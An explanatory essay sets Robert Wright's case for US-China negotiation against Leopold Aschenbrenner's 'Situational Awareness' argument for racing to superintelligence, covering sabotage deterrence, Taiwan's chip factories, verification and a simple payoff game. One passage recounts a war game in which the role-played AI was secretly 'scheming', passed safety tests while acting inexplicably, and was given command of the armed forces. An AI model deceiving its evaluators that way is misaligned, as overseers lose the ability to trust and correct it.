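# Robert Wright's criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

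## What Aschenbrenner proposed and where Wright answered him

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays arguing that the United States must reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly all fields) before China does, and that this will take a government project. Robert Wright, the journalist behind the NonZero newsletter and podcast, also expects AI to change the world radically, but he thinks such a race is itself a grave danger and that Washington should be negotiating with Beijing.

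Aschenbrenner had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than their makers. His series came out on 4 June (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024), the same day the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with him. It is 165 pages long (Fortune, 2025). The title, *Situational Awareness*, refers to an understanding of what is coming that Aschenbrenner thinks perhaps a few hundred people have, most of them in San Francisco.

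### The argument, step by step

The series *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) mixes forecasting, military history and exhortation. Aschenbrenner never sets out his argument as a proof, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. AGI is plausible by 2027. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the intellectual work of skilled humans across nearly all fields. Aschenbrenner gets to his date by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add about as much again. On top of that come "unhobbling" gains, such as giving a chatbot tools so that it can work as an agent. Four years of such growth separate GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, from GPT-4, his smart high-schooler, and he expects a second jump of that size by the end of 2027.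 It would produce models able to do an AI researcher's job. (The sums are loose. Two half-steps a year make a factor of 10,000 over four years, while his headline figure is about 100,000.)

2. Automated research then brings superintelligence quickly. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, hundreds of millions of AGIs take over AI research and squeeze a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Aschenbrenner expects the explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

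3. Superintelligence decides military power. Its owner would hold what people in the field call a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The comparison in *Situational Awareness* is with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 dead, the Iraqis between 20,000 and 50,000. One to three years' lead in superintelligence could count for as much, Aschenbrenner writes, and if the intelligence explosion is fast, a few months might do. He thinks the advantage would defeat even a nuclear deterrent: better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable launchers, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

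4. China can compete. Chinese models in mid-2024 were at best level with the second tier of American labs, and Aschenbrenner expected Western labs to stay well ahead by default. But Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the class that Nvidia used for its A100, and he put Huawei's AI chip at only two to three times worse value than Nvidia's equivalent. Electricity would limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and in ten years China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. The algorithms China could simply steal, given how poor security was at the American labs. It could also steal a finished model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and start an intelligence explosion of its own.

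5. A dictatorship that won could last for ever. Coups and revolts have always threatened dictators in the past. A ruler with obedient robot police, and with AI that could detect disloyalty, would have little to fear from either. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He cites its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, as reason enough not to bet on its restraint.

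6. So the United States and its allies must lead. They must lock down the laboratories, build the biggest clusters on American soil, put American AI to work for defence and, by 2027 or 2028, run a government project. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years, which he thinks would buy time for safety work, and he regards a treaty with China as fanciful while the race is close.

Aschenbrenner hedges these claims more than his tone suggests. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong and is describing the most likely scenario out of a wide range.

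The argument depends mainly on speed. If getting from AGI to superintelligence took many years, a country a few months behind might well catch up, and the conclusions about military dominance and the need to hurry would not follow. The argument also depends on the claim about dictatorship, which readers interested mainly in the technology can easily overlook. Without that claim, it would follow that some country will dominate, but not that it should be the United States.

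### What the Project would look like

Aschenbrenner predicts and supports a US government effort to build AGI, which he calls the Project and which is clearly modeled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Project*, the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects Washington to act late and then suddenly, as it did in March 2020, when the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies are inside the American AI labs. He does not expect the government to run the effort well at first, just as the physicist Enrico Fermi had to wait months for a $6,000 grant after Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt.

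Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, the national security state would be in charge, but it would not necessarily nationalise any company. He imagines something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the big cloud companies that own the computing power. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would provide trillions for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Since Congress and even the vice-president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, he suggests in a footnote that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time. He also points out that his scheme leaves more in private hands than is usual for weapons of mass destruction, since companies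 may make components for nuclear weapons but may not possess a finished one.

Aschenbrenner proposes one arrangement for close allies and another for all other countries, including dictatorships. The close allies would join a pact like the Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' nuclear work during the Second World War. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO democracies their industry. The coalition would offer all other countries a bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. Private firms would get the civilian applications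 once the worst danger had passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner says that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry, but that working at an AI lab changed his mind about this one. His main reason for not leaving superintelligence to a startup is espionage. He doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of the Chinese state, and he thinks this is in some sense reason enough on its own. He also worries that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He trusts courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders more than the AI labs' special governance structures, which in his words "collapsed the first time they were tested". (He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November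 2023 and took him back within days.) Finally, he distrusts the labs on safety, because commercial rivalry pushes them to hurry and he expects regulation to be far too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. This is the weakest of the three arguments as a case for government, because he concedes that he is not confident a government project would cope either.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He does forecast that Washington will take control in some form by 2027 or 2028, that the labs will combine, and that the money will be found. But he also advises the government to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion rather than in the middle of it. He wants an immediate security crackdown, a broad coalition, and serious thought about the chain of command, which he says almost nobody is giving it. He leaves open whether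 the Project will be competent.

Aschenbrenner's forecast is hard to separate from his advocacy, though. The same chapter calls the Project the only sane option available, and "America must lead" is one of three tenets of the outlook he calls "AGI Realism" at the end of the series. The forecast is also quietly persuasive. If the government is bound to take over and race, the only question left is how well it races, and a reader may not notice that this excludes the choice Wright wants to discuss, between racing and negotiating.

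### Wright before the series, and after it

Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* that Wright has written for *The New Republic*, *Time* and *The Atlantic*, and founded the video-interview site Bloggingheads.tv long before podcasts were common. His newsletter is named after his 2000 book *Nonzero*, which argues that non-zero-sum situations, in which both sides can gain or both can lose, have largely shaped human history. His other long-standing theme is cognitive empathy, which means understanding how a situation looks to someone else without necessarily sympathising. He was under contract for a book on that subject when he tried GPT-4 in 2023 and decided to write about AI instead. That book, *The God Test*, was published in June 2026. In a *Lawfare* podcast, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discuss its call for new forms of international governance.

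Wright had taken his position on China a year before Aschenbrenner published. Wright (2023), in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, argued on 7 June 2023 that a cold war between the two AI superpowers was "a recipe for apocalypse"; *The Washington Post* ran a slightly different version. He was responding to Altman's Senate testimony the month before, when discussion in Washington centred on licences and domestic rules, which Wright thought inadequate. He wanted a change in foreign policy as large as the one that George Kennan's "X" article prompted in 1947. Kennan had argued for containing the Soviet Union, whereas Wright wanted to engage China and draw it into an international effort to guide AI. He deliberately did not rest his case on the most extreme scenarios, arguing that a reader who expected AI only to destabilise societies already had reason enough to agree.

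So *Situational Awareness* did not convert Wright to a new position, and he does not appear to have written a NonZero article about it. On 19 June 2024, fifteen days after the series came out, he recorded an episode of his podcast, *Brave New AI World* (2024), with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. One chapter is about whether superintelligence is "the super-weapon of the future", and another, for subscribers, is about "China-phobia and non-zero-sum dynamics". NonZero's description of the episode does not mention Aschenbrenner, so the timing and topics suggest a reply to him but do not establish one.

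In November 2024, NonZero published "AI Surrenders to the Military Industrial Complex", which reported that Anthropic and Meta had agreed to let the US military use their language models. Wright summarised the article soon afterwards in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, and said he cared most about the part on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that autumn, included a short plan for a coalition of democracies to pull ahead in AI and then offer its adversaries terms. Wright objected that Amodei had accepted the idea of an existential struggle between democracies and autocracies, an idea Wright thinks tends to be self-fulfilling.

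That episode is the most reliable record of what Wright thinks of Aschenbrenner. Wright recorded it on 26 November 2024 with Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host. Labenz published the whole conversation for free, while NonZero kept the second half for subscribers. Wright was trying to explain why so many people in AI had become China hawks, who favour confronting China and staying ahead of it over accommodating it. He called *Situational Awareness* "an earlier landmark" than Amodei's essay and, unlike that essay, a full-length argument for hawkishness. He said he did not see in it the familiarity with international affairs that he would want from someone recommending a course that "may get the world blown up".

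Wright's later, harsher remarks are about Amodei. He was talking about Amodei when he spoke of a "suicidal ideology" to Lichtenberg in 2026, and a NonZero Newsletter article denied that Amodei was a hero. Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's views overlap enough that much of this criticism applies to both, but not all of it does. For example, Labenz read Amodei as expecting a less sudden jump to superintelligence than Aschenbrenner does.

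On The Cognitive Revolution, Wright also described the series slightly inaccurately. He took the dominance it promises to be not mainly about weapons, and gave an example he said he had just made up, in which an AI is told to infiltrate Chinese social media and turn people against their government. Aschenbrenner's examples are overwhelmingly military. If anything, the mistake weakens Wright's case, because the prospect of losing its nuclear deterrent should alarm Beijing much more than a propaganda campaign would.

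Wright also complained that the series leaves fundamental assumptions unaddressed or even unstated. As a general charge, this is too strong. Aschenbrenner argues at length that progress will be fast and the military payoff large, warns that a close race would force both sides to abandon caution, and expects the incentives for a first strike to be tremendous. The complaint is fairer when applied to how the plan looks to China. Aschenbrenner assumes that China will start racing once it understands what AGI is worth, and he foresees that it might try to sabotage a winning American project. But he says much less about whether the American effort to get ahead would itself make China more dangerous in the years before anyone has won.

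## Would an American lead make the world safer?

Aschenbrenner thinks an American lead would make the world safer, and he is as concerned with accidents as with conquest. In *Situational Awareness* he expects the people running an intelligence explosion to face the unsolved problem of how to trust systems much smarter than themselves. They might need to pause for six months partway through, or move a large share of their chips from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead. If the lead were only two months, a rival would overtake it during the pause, so both countries would go through the most dangerous period at full speed. Aschenbrenner thinks even winning such a race might be a pyrrhic victory. Each side would keep inventing weapons that upset the military balance, and if the labs were still insecure, countries such as North Korea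 might be close behind with stolen models.

Aschenbrenner thinks a long lead would also give Washington bargaining power. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China the bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. He expects China would agree because it would know it had lost. Nobody would then need to use a decisive strategic advantage, as long as both sides could see it coming.

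It is hard to dispute that a lead gives the leader more time, and Wright does not really do so. But time helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and it is not obvious that the leader would. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz described a four-hour war game he had just played at a conference in Berkeley. It was set in 2027, with Chinese AI a little behind American AI at every stage. The player representing the AI systems had secretly rolled dice to decide whether they were benevolent or scheming. Labenz played the safety teams, among other roles. The AIs passed his tests but sometimes behaved in ways he could not explain, so he asked the player running OpenAI for speed limits, and the player refused because of China. Later the Chinese side saw its options running out and went to war over Taiwan. The players gave America about an even chance of winning until the president handed the armed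 forces to the AI, which won. The AI's player revealed that it was benign only after China had accepted a face-saving peace.

A few specialists improvising for an afternoon cannot show how governments would behave. Aschenbrenner could also fairly reply that their exercise depicted exactly the close race he warns about. But the United States would have a shorter lead before it had a two-year one, and China would be watching the lead grow.

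### Would China wait?

Aschenbrenner knows that an American lead might not make the world safer. He wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent "last-ditch" sabotage, and in the final footnote of his chapter on China he predicts a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains a permanent lead. But he gives no reason to expect China to hold off until the offer arrives. An attack would do China more harm than good while the American lead is small, and it would be hopeless once the lead is decisive. In between, China could still do real damage and would have the most to lose by waiting, but Aschenbrenner's offer comes at the end of that period.

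Wright described the danger most precisely in June 2026, in a conversation with Rozenshtein on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026). He said that if two superpowers both believe superintelligence brings total dominance, the one slightly behind has a strong incentive to act first, possibly with military strikes, and in this case both have nuclear weapons. The incentive exists whether or not the belief is true. Wright was criticising Amodei, but Aschenbrenner shares the premise, since he thinks a few months' lead could be decisive. The objection is awkward for Aschenbrenner because it gets stronger as his argument becomes more convincing, since a Chinese official who found *Situational Awareness* overblown would not have this reason to attack.

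An exchange at the Berkeley conference suggests that China's reaction had received little thought. A former member of the US national security establishment gave a talk about staying ahead of China through chip restrictions, domestic production and closer ties between government and the labs. Labenz asked what China would do in response. The speaker admitted that he had no good answer, and his most hopeful idea was that Trump likes making deals.

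In his own 2024 criticism of the series, Wright mocked the idea that Americans could spend years making the Chinese hate them and then, at the moment of victory, announce that "actually, we're nice guys". He also doubted that a country with a new president every four years could carry out anything so subtle. Aschenbrenner has a partial answer, because his deal relies more on China's lack of alternatives than on its goodwill. But China would have no way to enforce an American promise of non-interference, so it would still have to trust the promise.

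The history of nuclear weapons also supports Aschenbrenner less than he thinks. He calls American leadership backed by a non-proliferation bargain the only path "that's been shown to work". But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, nearly twenty years after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union helped write it. Two rivals that could destroy each other agreed to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States got no such agreement from Moscow during its four years of monopoly.

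Wright's broader objection is that talk of a struggle between democracies and autocracies is self-fulfilling, partly because of sanctions. When Washington sanctions several autocracies, they draw closer together, and the resulting bloc looks like proof that the struggle was real. Each side also mistakes the other's defensive measures for offensive ones, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Wright sees no good evidence that China wants to impose its form of government on other countries, and he suspects Americans of projecting their own habits onto it. On *Scaling Laws* he said that China had not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, whereas the United States had done so illegally an average of at least once per president.

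This last argument is weaker against Aschenbrenner than against Amodei, and Wright conceded to Labenz that a scenario like Aschenbrenner's does not depend on the assumption about exporting autocracy. Aschenbrenner worries about what any dictatorship might do with unlimited power, and China's restraint while other countries could still retaliate is weak evidence of how it would use such power. Wright agrees that China should not have that power, but he does not want the United States to dominate either.

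### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people who take superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner does have concluded that China would certainly act. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper tries to build a stable arrangement, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), on the expectation that China would act.

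Hendrycks and colleagues consider a country that sees a rival racing to build superintelligence. The rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI, and could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control. Either way, the country has good reason to sabotage the project, and they think it could. It might begin by secretly degrading the rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each side knows this about the other, neither dares to race. The argument is modelled on mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking one another because the victim could always retaliate.

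Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Wright that China would not wait while the United States built superintelligence. They criticise a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a Manhattan Project to build it. Satellites could easily spot the site, they write, and "China would not sit idle". They also fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest tolerable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

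Their historical examples give their argument less support. Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But neither attack happened, and China tested its bomb in 1964. Governments have sometimes accepted a frightening change in the balance of power because the alternative was war. Aschenbrenner could cite the same cases in his favour, although a rival's first bomb is a smaller threat than the total dominance he predicts.

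Wright interviewed Hendrycks when the proposal came out and explained his main disagreement in an accompanying essay, *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*. He wrote that the dynamic is real but that he does not find it very plausible as a stabilising force, because the rules are fuzzier than those of nuclear deterrence and each side's actions are easier to misread. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a data centre running an intelligence explosion would look much the same from outside as one designing drugs. Nuclear retaliation also follows an attack that everyone can see, while AI sabotage has to come before the thing it is meant to prevent, based on a guess about what the rival is doing.

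Such a system would need governments with cognitive empathy, meaning that they are good at judging when a rival feels threatened. Wright thinks the United States has historically been very bad at this. His example is the chip controls, which *Superintelligence Strategy* supports and which he suspects China finds much more threatening than American officials realise. If he is right, the United States could cross a Chinese red line without knowing it was there. But Wright is also guessing at China's view, and imagining a rival's perspective does not show whether one has imagined it correctly.

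Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They list defining thresholds and signalling intent among the "wicked" problems of deterrence, meaning open-ended problems that no technical fix will settle, and they call the regime only potentially stable. To steady it, they suggest that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection of them. They also argue that MAIM already describes the superpowers' situation, so rejecting MAIM would not change that situation. That reply is fair but limited, because Wright accepts the description and denies that it is reassuring. Their remedies would also require much of the openness between governments that he says the race is destroying.

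Aschenbrenner's best hope is that sabotage will prove harder than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. The much tighter security he wants at American labs would help, since it would keep out saboteurs as well as spies. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat a rival could still make would be a missile strike, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable.

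### Taiwan's chip factories

Wright's favourite example of a threat Washington has failed to notice is Taiwan. He told Labenz that the lack of discussion had been driving him "a little crazy". The only person he had found who had written about it was Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist he had interviewed the month before. Wright's argument has four steps, some stronger than others.

Taiwan makes the world's best chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, estimated that one company, TSMC, made around 90 percent of leading-edge chips in 2023. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, point out that those chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, and they doubt that the United States can achieve much independence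 before 2030. Aschenbrenner also saw the danger of this concentration, and asked readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960.

American controls have cut China off from these chips. Until a few years ago both countries depended on TSMC, so a war over Taiwan would have hurt both. Wright assumes that none of TSMC's factories would still work after a war. The Americans might bomb them as they left. *The Taiwan Debate Is Heading in a Dangerous Direction*, in The Wire China, reports that some people in the United States have urged the government to consider this. Or ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC relies on, could stop servicing the machines.

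Wright concludes from this that China has lost a reason to spare the factories. CFR's analysis casts doubt on how much that reason ever mattered. Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, and CFR expects that it would attack if Taiwan declared independence, whatever the economic damage. This does not refute Wright, who is talking about what China would lose by invading, not why it would invade, and CFR agrees that the chip industry discourages an invasion by increasing those losses. But it does suggest that the change Wright describes is modest, because Beijing will decide mainly on political grounds. China also still needs ordinary chips for its cars, phones and machines, so the controls have weakened the deterrent without removing it. In 2023 China was importing more than $400 billion worth of semiconductors a year from all sources.

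Two other common objections are good answers to the claim that China would invade Taiwan to get its chips, but Wright doesn't make that claim. He thinks China might invade for other reasons and mind less if the factories were destroyed. The first objection, from *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (Defense Priorities, 2024), is that the chip industry is a weak incentive for an invasion. The second, from an article in War on the Rocks, is that China could not use captured factories, because TSMC depends on foreign suppliers.

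The last step is the most alarming, because if the United States came close to AGI, wrecking the factories could become an aim in itself for China, as a way to deny the Americans their chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who work at two Washington research centres, make much the same case and add that China has an incentive to act soon, before TSMC's American plants can replace the Taiwanese ones. But they also stress the obstacles. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have cast doubt on its army's readiness. Its leaders may also regard talk of AGI as hype, since they seem more interested in putting AI to practical use. Labenz relayed a similar argument from the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks TSMC is still standing because the Chinese government does not really believe that an AI takeoff is coming.

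Destroying TSMC would stop the supply of new chips, but chips already in American data centres would keep working. If AGI were a few months away, an attack on Taiwan would come too late to matter, and a government desperate to stop AGI would have to attack the data centres. Attacking the factories makes more sense for a government that expects the race to last for years. But in a race that long, a short lead is worth less, and China has less reason to panic about one.

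Despite these risks, there is a case for the controls, which Aschenbrenner called "incredibly prescient". They lengthen the American lead by slowing China down, without requiring American labs to go faster, which is a real advantage if the purpose of a lead is to buy time for safety. Aschenbrenner doubted that the controls would be decisive, because he thought China could build adequate AI chips with its existing technology, but they seem to have had more effect than he expected. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that a shortage of computing power forced the Chinese lab DeepSeek to delay a model. In 2026 its competitor Moonshot stopped taking new paid subscribers for its Kimi K3 model, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* cites as a case where the chip limits constrained a Chinese lab. The same episode's notes mention LongCat, a model that the Chinese company Meituan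 trained on domestic chips. This gives some support to Wright's view that the controls push China to build a chip industry that no longer needs Taiwan's.

The early controls also left a large gap. Labenz told Wright that in 2024 Chinese companies could still rent a great deal of computing power from American suppliers, for instance at an Amazon data centre in Singapore, and train advanced models there. He said Washington might restrict this next.

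Restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent Nvidia's best chips abroad serves Aschenbrenner's purposes because it slows the Chinese labs further. But TSMC makes those chips, and being able to rent them gives China some stake in TSMC's factories. By Wright's argument about Taiwan, reducing that stake is a drawback.

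## Could the United States and China agree on limits?

Wright thinks the two countries could agree on limits, but he has always explained why they should more clearly than how they could. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2024, he called his own answer vague. Discussing the MAIM proposal in 2025, he preferred dialogue and agreed rules to a standoff based on threats of sabotage. He gave his fullest account in June 2026, in *The God Test* and interviews about it. That November, he went further and called for a national pause.

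### "But China!"

*The God Test* places AI in the history of life. Cells joined into organisms, organisms into societies, and human societies into a web of trade and communication that the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin named the noosphere in 1923. Kuo, in *But China!*, an episode of the China podcast Sinica, takes the book to claim that such a "global brain" is now necessary as well as possible. Wright expects some form of worldwide coordination in any case, but he worries that people may assemble it hastily in a crisis instead of building it slowly and by consent. His practical case does not depend on this argument, which does not show whether the United States and China will sign an agreement in the next few years.

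Wright makes the practical case in reply to the "But China!" argument, which holds that China will win if the United States regulates AI or slows it down. In his conversation with Rozenshtein on *Scaling Laws*, Wright said that some people in Silicon Valley find the phrase convenient for fighting regulation, but that he considers Amodei sincere. His main answer to both is that some dangers cross borders. AI might help a terrorist group make a virus far worse than Covid, or a hacking program might copy itself from one data centre to the next. American policy cannot prevent either if the work happens abroad, so Americans will need some way of knowing that nobody elsewhere is building certain kinds of AI.

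Aschenbrenner would answer that a dominant America could forbid such systems everywhere, which is roughly the purpose of his non-proliferation bargain. So both men think somebody has to monitor AI developers in other countries, but they disagree about whether the Americans should be monitored in return.

Wright wants a balance in which neither country dominates. He prefers the phrase "global governance" to "world government", partly because it annoys fewer people and partly because he wants something less centralised. He worries that a world state that turned totalitarian would have no rivals left to resist it, which is close to Aschenbrenner's own fear of a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Wright would therefore move towards a world state only as far as the technology requires, and he thinks the United States and China could do a lot by themselves.

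### Reaching an agreement and checking it

In The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, Labenz asked Wright how he would run American policy towards China. Wright joked that a secretary of state who took his advice would struggle to keep the job. He would start by no longer trying to govern other countries. Sanctions and regime change rarely work, he said, and often hurt the people they are supposed to help. He would return to the spirit of the UN Charter, which focuses on aggression across borders. He would also stop threatening China when threats gain nothing, and he would talk to Beijing about AI, as he was glad to see Trump starting to do. Eventually the two countries might see each other as competitors rather than adversaries.

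Wright concedes that verifying compliance with an AI agreement will be much harder than with a nuclear one. He would combine formal monitoring with what he calls "organic transparency", the knowledge that countries pick up about each other through ordinary business, science and travel. During the Cold War, he says, Americans were fairly sure that Britain and France were not plotting against them, partly because so many people traveled between the countries. He accepts that hostile countries can make a few useful deals but doubts that these will be enough.

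Organic transparency would probably reveal more about the general mood and direction of Chinese research than about a secret project. Israel was on friendly terms with the United States when it began building a reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s, but in the 1960s it hid the site's plutonium plant from visiting American inspectors. Good relations were no substitute for inspection in that case, and the inspections failed too. Openness could still help expose a secret AI project, because the project would need many skilled people and people tend to talk.

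Wright was exasperated that Anthropic, which had long expected AI to speed up AI development, was only now proposing to study how a pause might work. Labenz replied that other people had been thinking about this for years. Some of them want chips that disclose their location. A more ambitious proposal is for whole data centres to report reliably whether they are training a new model or just running an existing one. Labenz said these proposals were still partly ideas and needed serious engineering.

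Monitoring an agreement would also be politically difficult, as one of Wright's own stories illustrates. He believes, without being certain, that about thirty years ago China ordered a Boeing aircraft for its leader and that it arrived full of American listening devices, including some in the bedroom. Wright says everyone in China has heard this story, but Labenz had not heard it. Wright told it to show how differently the two countries see each other. But a government that remembers such an episode will be slow to let American monitoring equipment into its data centres, even if engineers solve the technical problems.

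Wright says almost nothing about enforcement. When Labenz pressed him for next steps, his answer included no limit on computing power or on any particular kind of AI, no inspection body, and no penalty for cheating. "If we fail, we fail," he said, arguing that the attempt is in America's interest even if the odds are poor. That argument is reasonable if a failed agreement leaves the United States no worse off, but Aschenbrenner thinks it could leave the United States permanently behind.

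### Aschenbrenner's breakout argument

Aschenbrenner argues that a government has little reason to accept limits on superintelligence unless it believes in it. A government that does may want a treaty because it takes the safety risks seriously, but it will also be tempted to cheat, because being a few months behind could mean being behind for ever.

In *The God Test*, Wright is more hopeful about the effects of that belief. Drawing on Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, he suggests that AI will frighten people into cooperating as it becomes more godlike, whereas Aschenbrenner expects fear to make them race. Either could happen, depending on whether officials are more afraid of the AI or of each other.

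Aschenbrenner worries that under any agreement, a country could attempt breakout, secretly or suddenly abandoning the agreement to reach a decisive lead. He argues that the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because they left each superpower with thousands of warheads, enough to destroy the other side even if that side cheated and built more. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be unstable, because the first country to build some in secret would dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner thinks limits on AI would also be unstable. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a country that starts a crash programme can overwhelm everyone who kept their word, and each government will be tempted to cheat partly because it fears that the other is about to.

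Aschenbrenner also says that the arms limits after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, made a fast-changing situation less stable. He adds that climate treaties have gone badly even though climate is a much easier problem. He therefore wants the United States to establish its lead before any agreement, so that an attempt to break out of the agreement could no longer succeed.

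The naval treaty was not as clear a failure as he implies. Britain, the United States and Japan signed it in 1922, and it restrained battleship building until Japan left at the end of 1936. Most people who want to slow AI down would be very happy with fourteen years of restraint. But battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, while an intelligence explosion might take less than a year and happen inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

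A limit on computing power would also be hard to maintain if algorithms improve as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, because the computing power needed for a given result would fall tenfold every two years. A limit that was safe when the two countries signed it would be ten times too loose two years later. They would have to keep tightening the limit or slow down research on algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

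Aschenbrenner's breakout argument also counts against his own proposal, because it gives China an equally good reason to distrust an agreement that leaves the United States ahead.

### A two-player example

A simple game shows which of these disagreements matter most. The numbers are only illustrative. In each box, the first number is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets.

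| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Aschenbrenner essentially views an AI treaty as a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

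Now suppose that a country racing alone gets only 2, because its rival sabotages the project or because it loses control of its own AI. Let *p* be the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. Both countries might still race, because each should race if it expects the other to. But a country that trusts its rival to show restraint no longer has a reason to cheat.

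More generally, if racing alone is worth *T*, restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *T*). With *T* at 2.5, each side has to be more than 67% sure the other will show restraint. With *T* at 3 or above, restraint is never the better choice, however much the two sides trust each other. This is a problem for Wright's emphasis on better relations, because trust helps only if both governments already think winning the race alone would be worth less than shared restraint.

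Wright has reasons to value winning the race much less than Aschenbrenner does. China might attack before the race was over, and he doubts that the alignment of superintelligent systems can be taken for granted. He also argues that a headlong race would cause so much disorder at home that it could open a "backdoor" to the authoritarianism it was supposed to prevent. Aschenbrenner accepts the first two dangers but thinks a long lead would make them manageable.

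Governments will act on the payoffs they believe in, which may not be the real ones. The belief in total dominance that Wright considers so destabilising would also keep *T* near 4 and make an agreement very hard to sustain. For his proposal to work, officials in both capitals would have to take the danger of losing control at least as seriously as the prospect of dominance.

Verification can change the result even if the prize for undetected cheating stays at 4. Suppose inspectors have a two-in-three chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing as well, after which both get 1. The cheat then gets 2 on average, and the country that kept its word gets two thirds of a point instead of nothing. Restraint is then the better choice for each side if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to restrain. Inspection can therefore be rather unreliable and still make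 a large difference, provided that it is fast. If an intelligence explosion takes less than a year, inspectors might have only weeks to catch a cheat.

Rivals also often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again. With the original numbers, a country that cheats gains one extra point in the first round and then loses two in every later round, because its rival starts racing too. A government that cares about the future would therefore not cheat. But the threat of retaliation works only if there are later rounds. If the first country to reach superintelligence can disarm the other, the other will be unable to retaliate.

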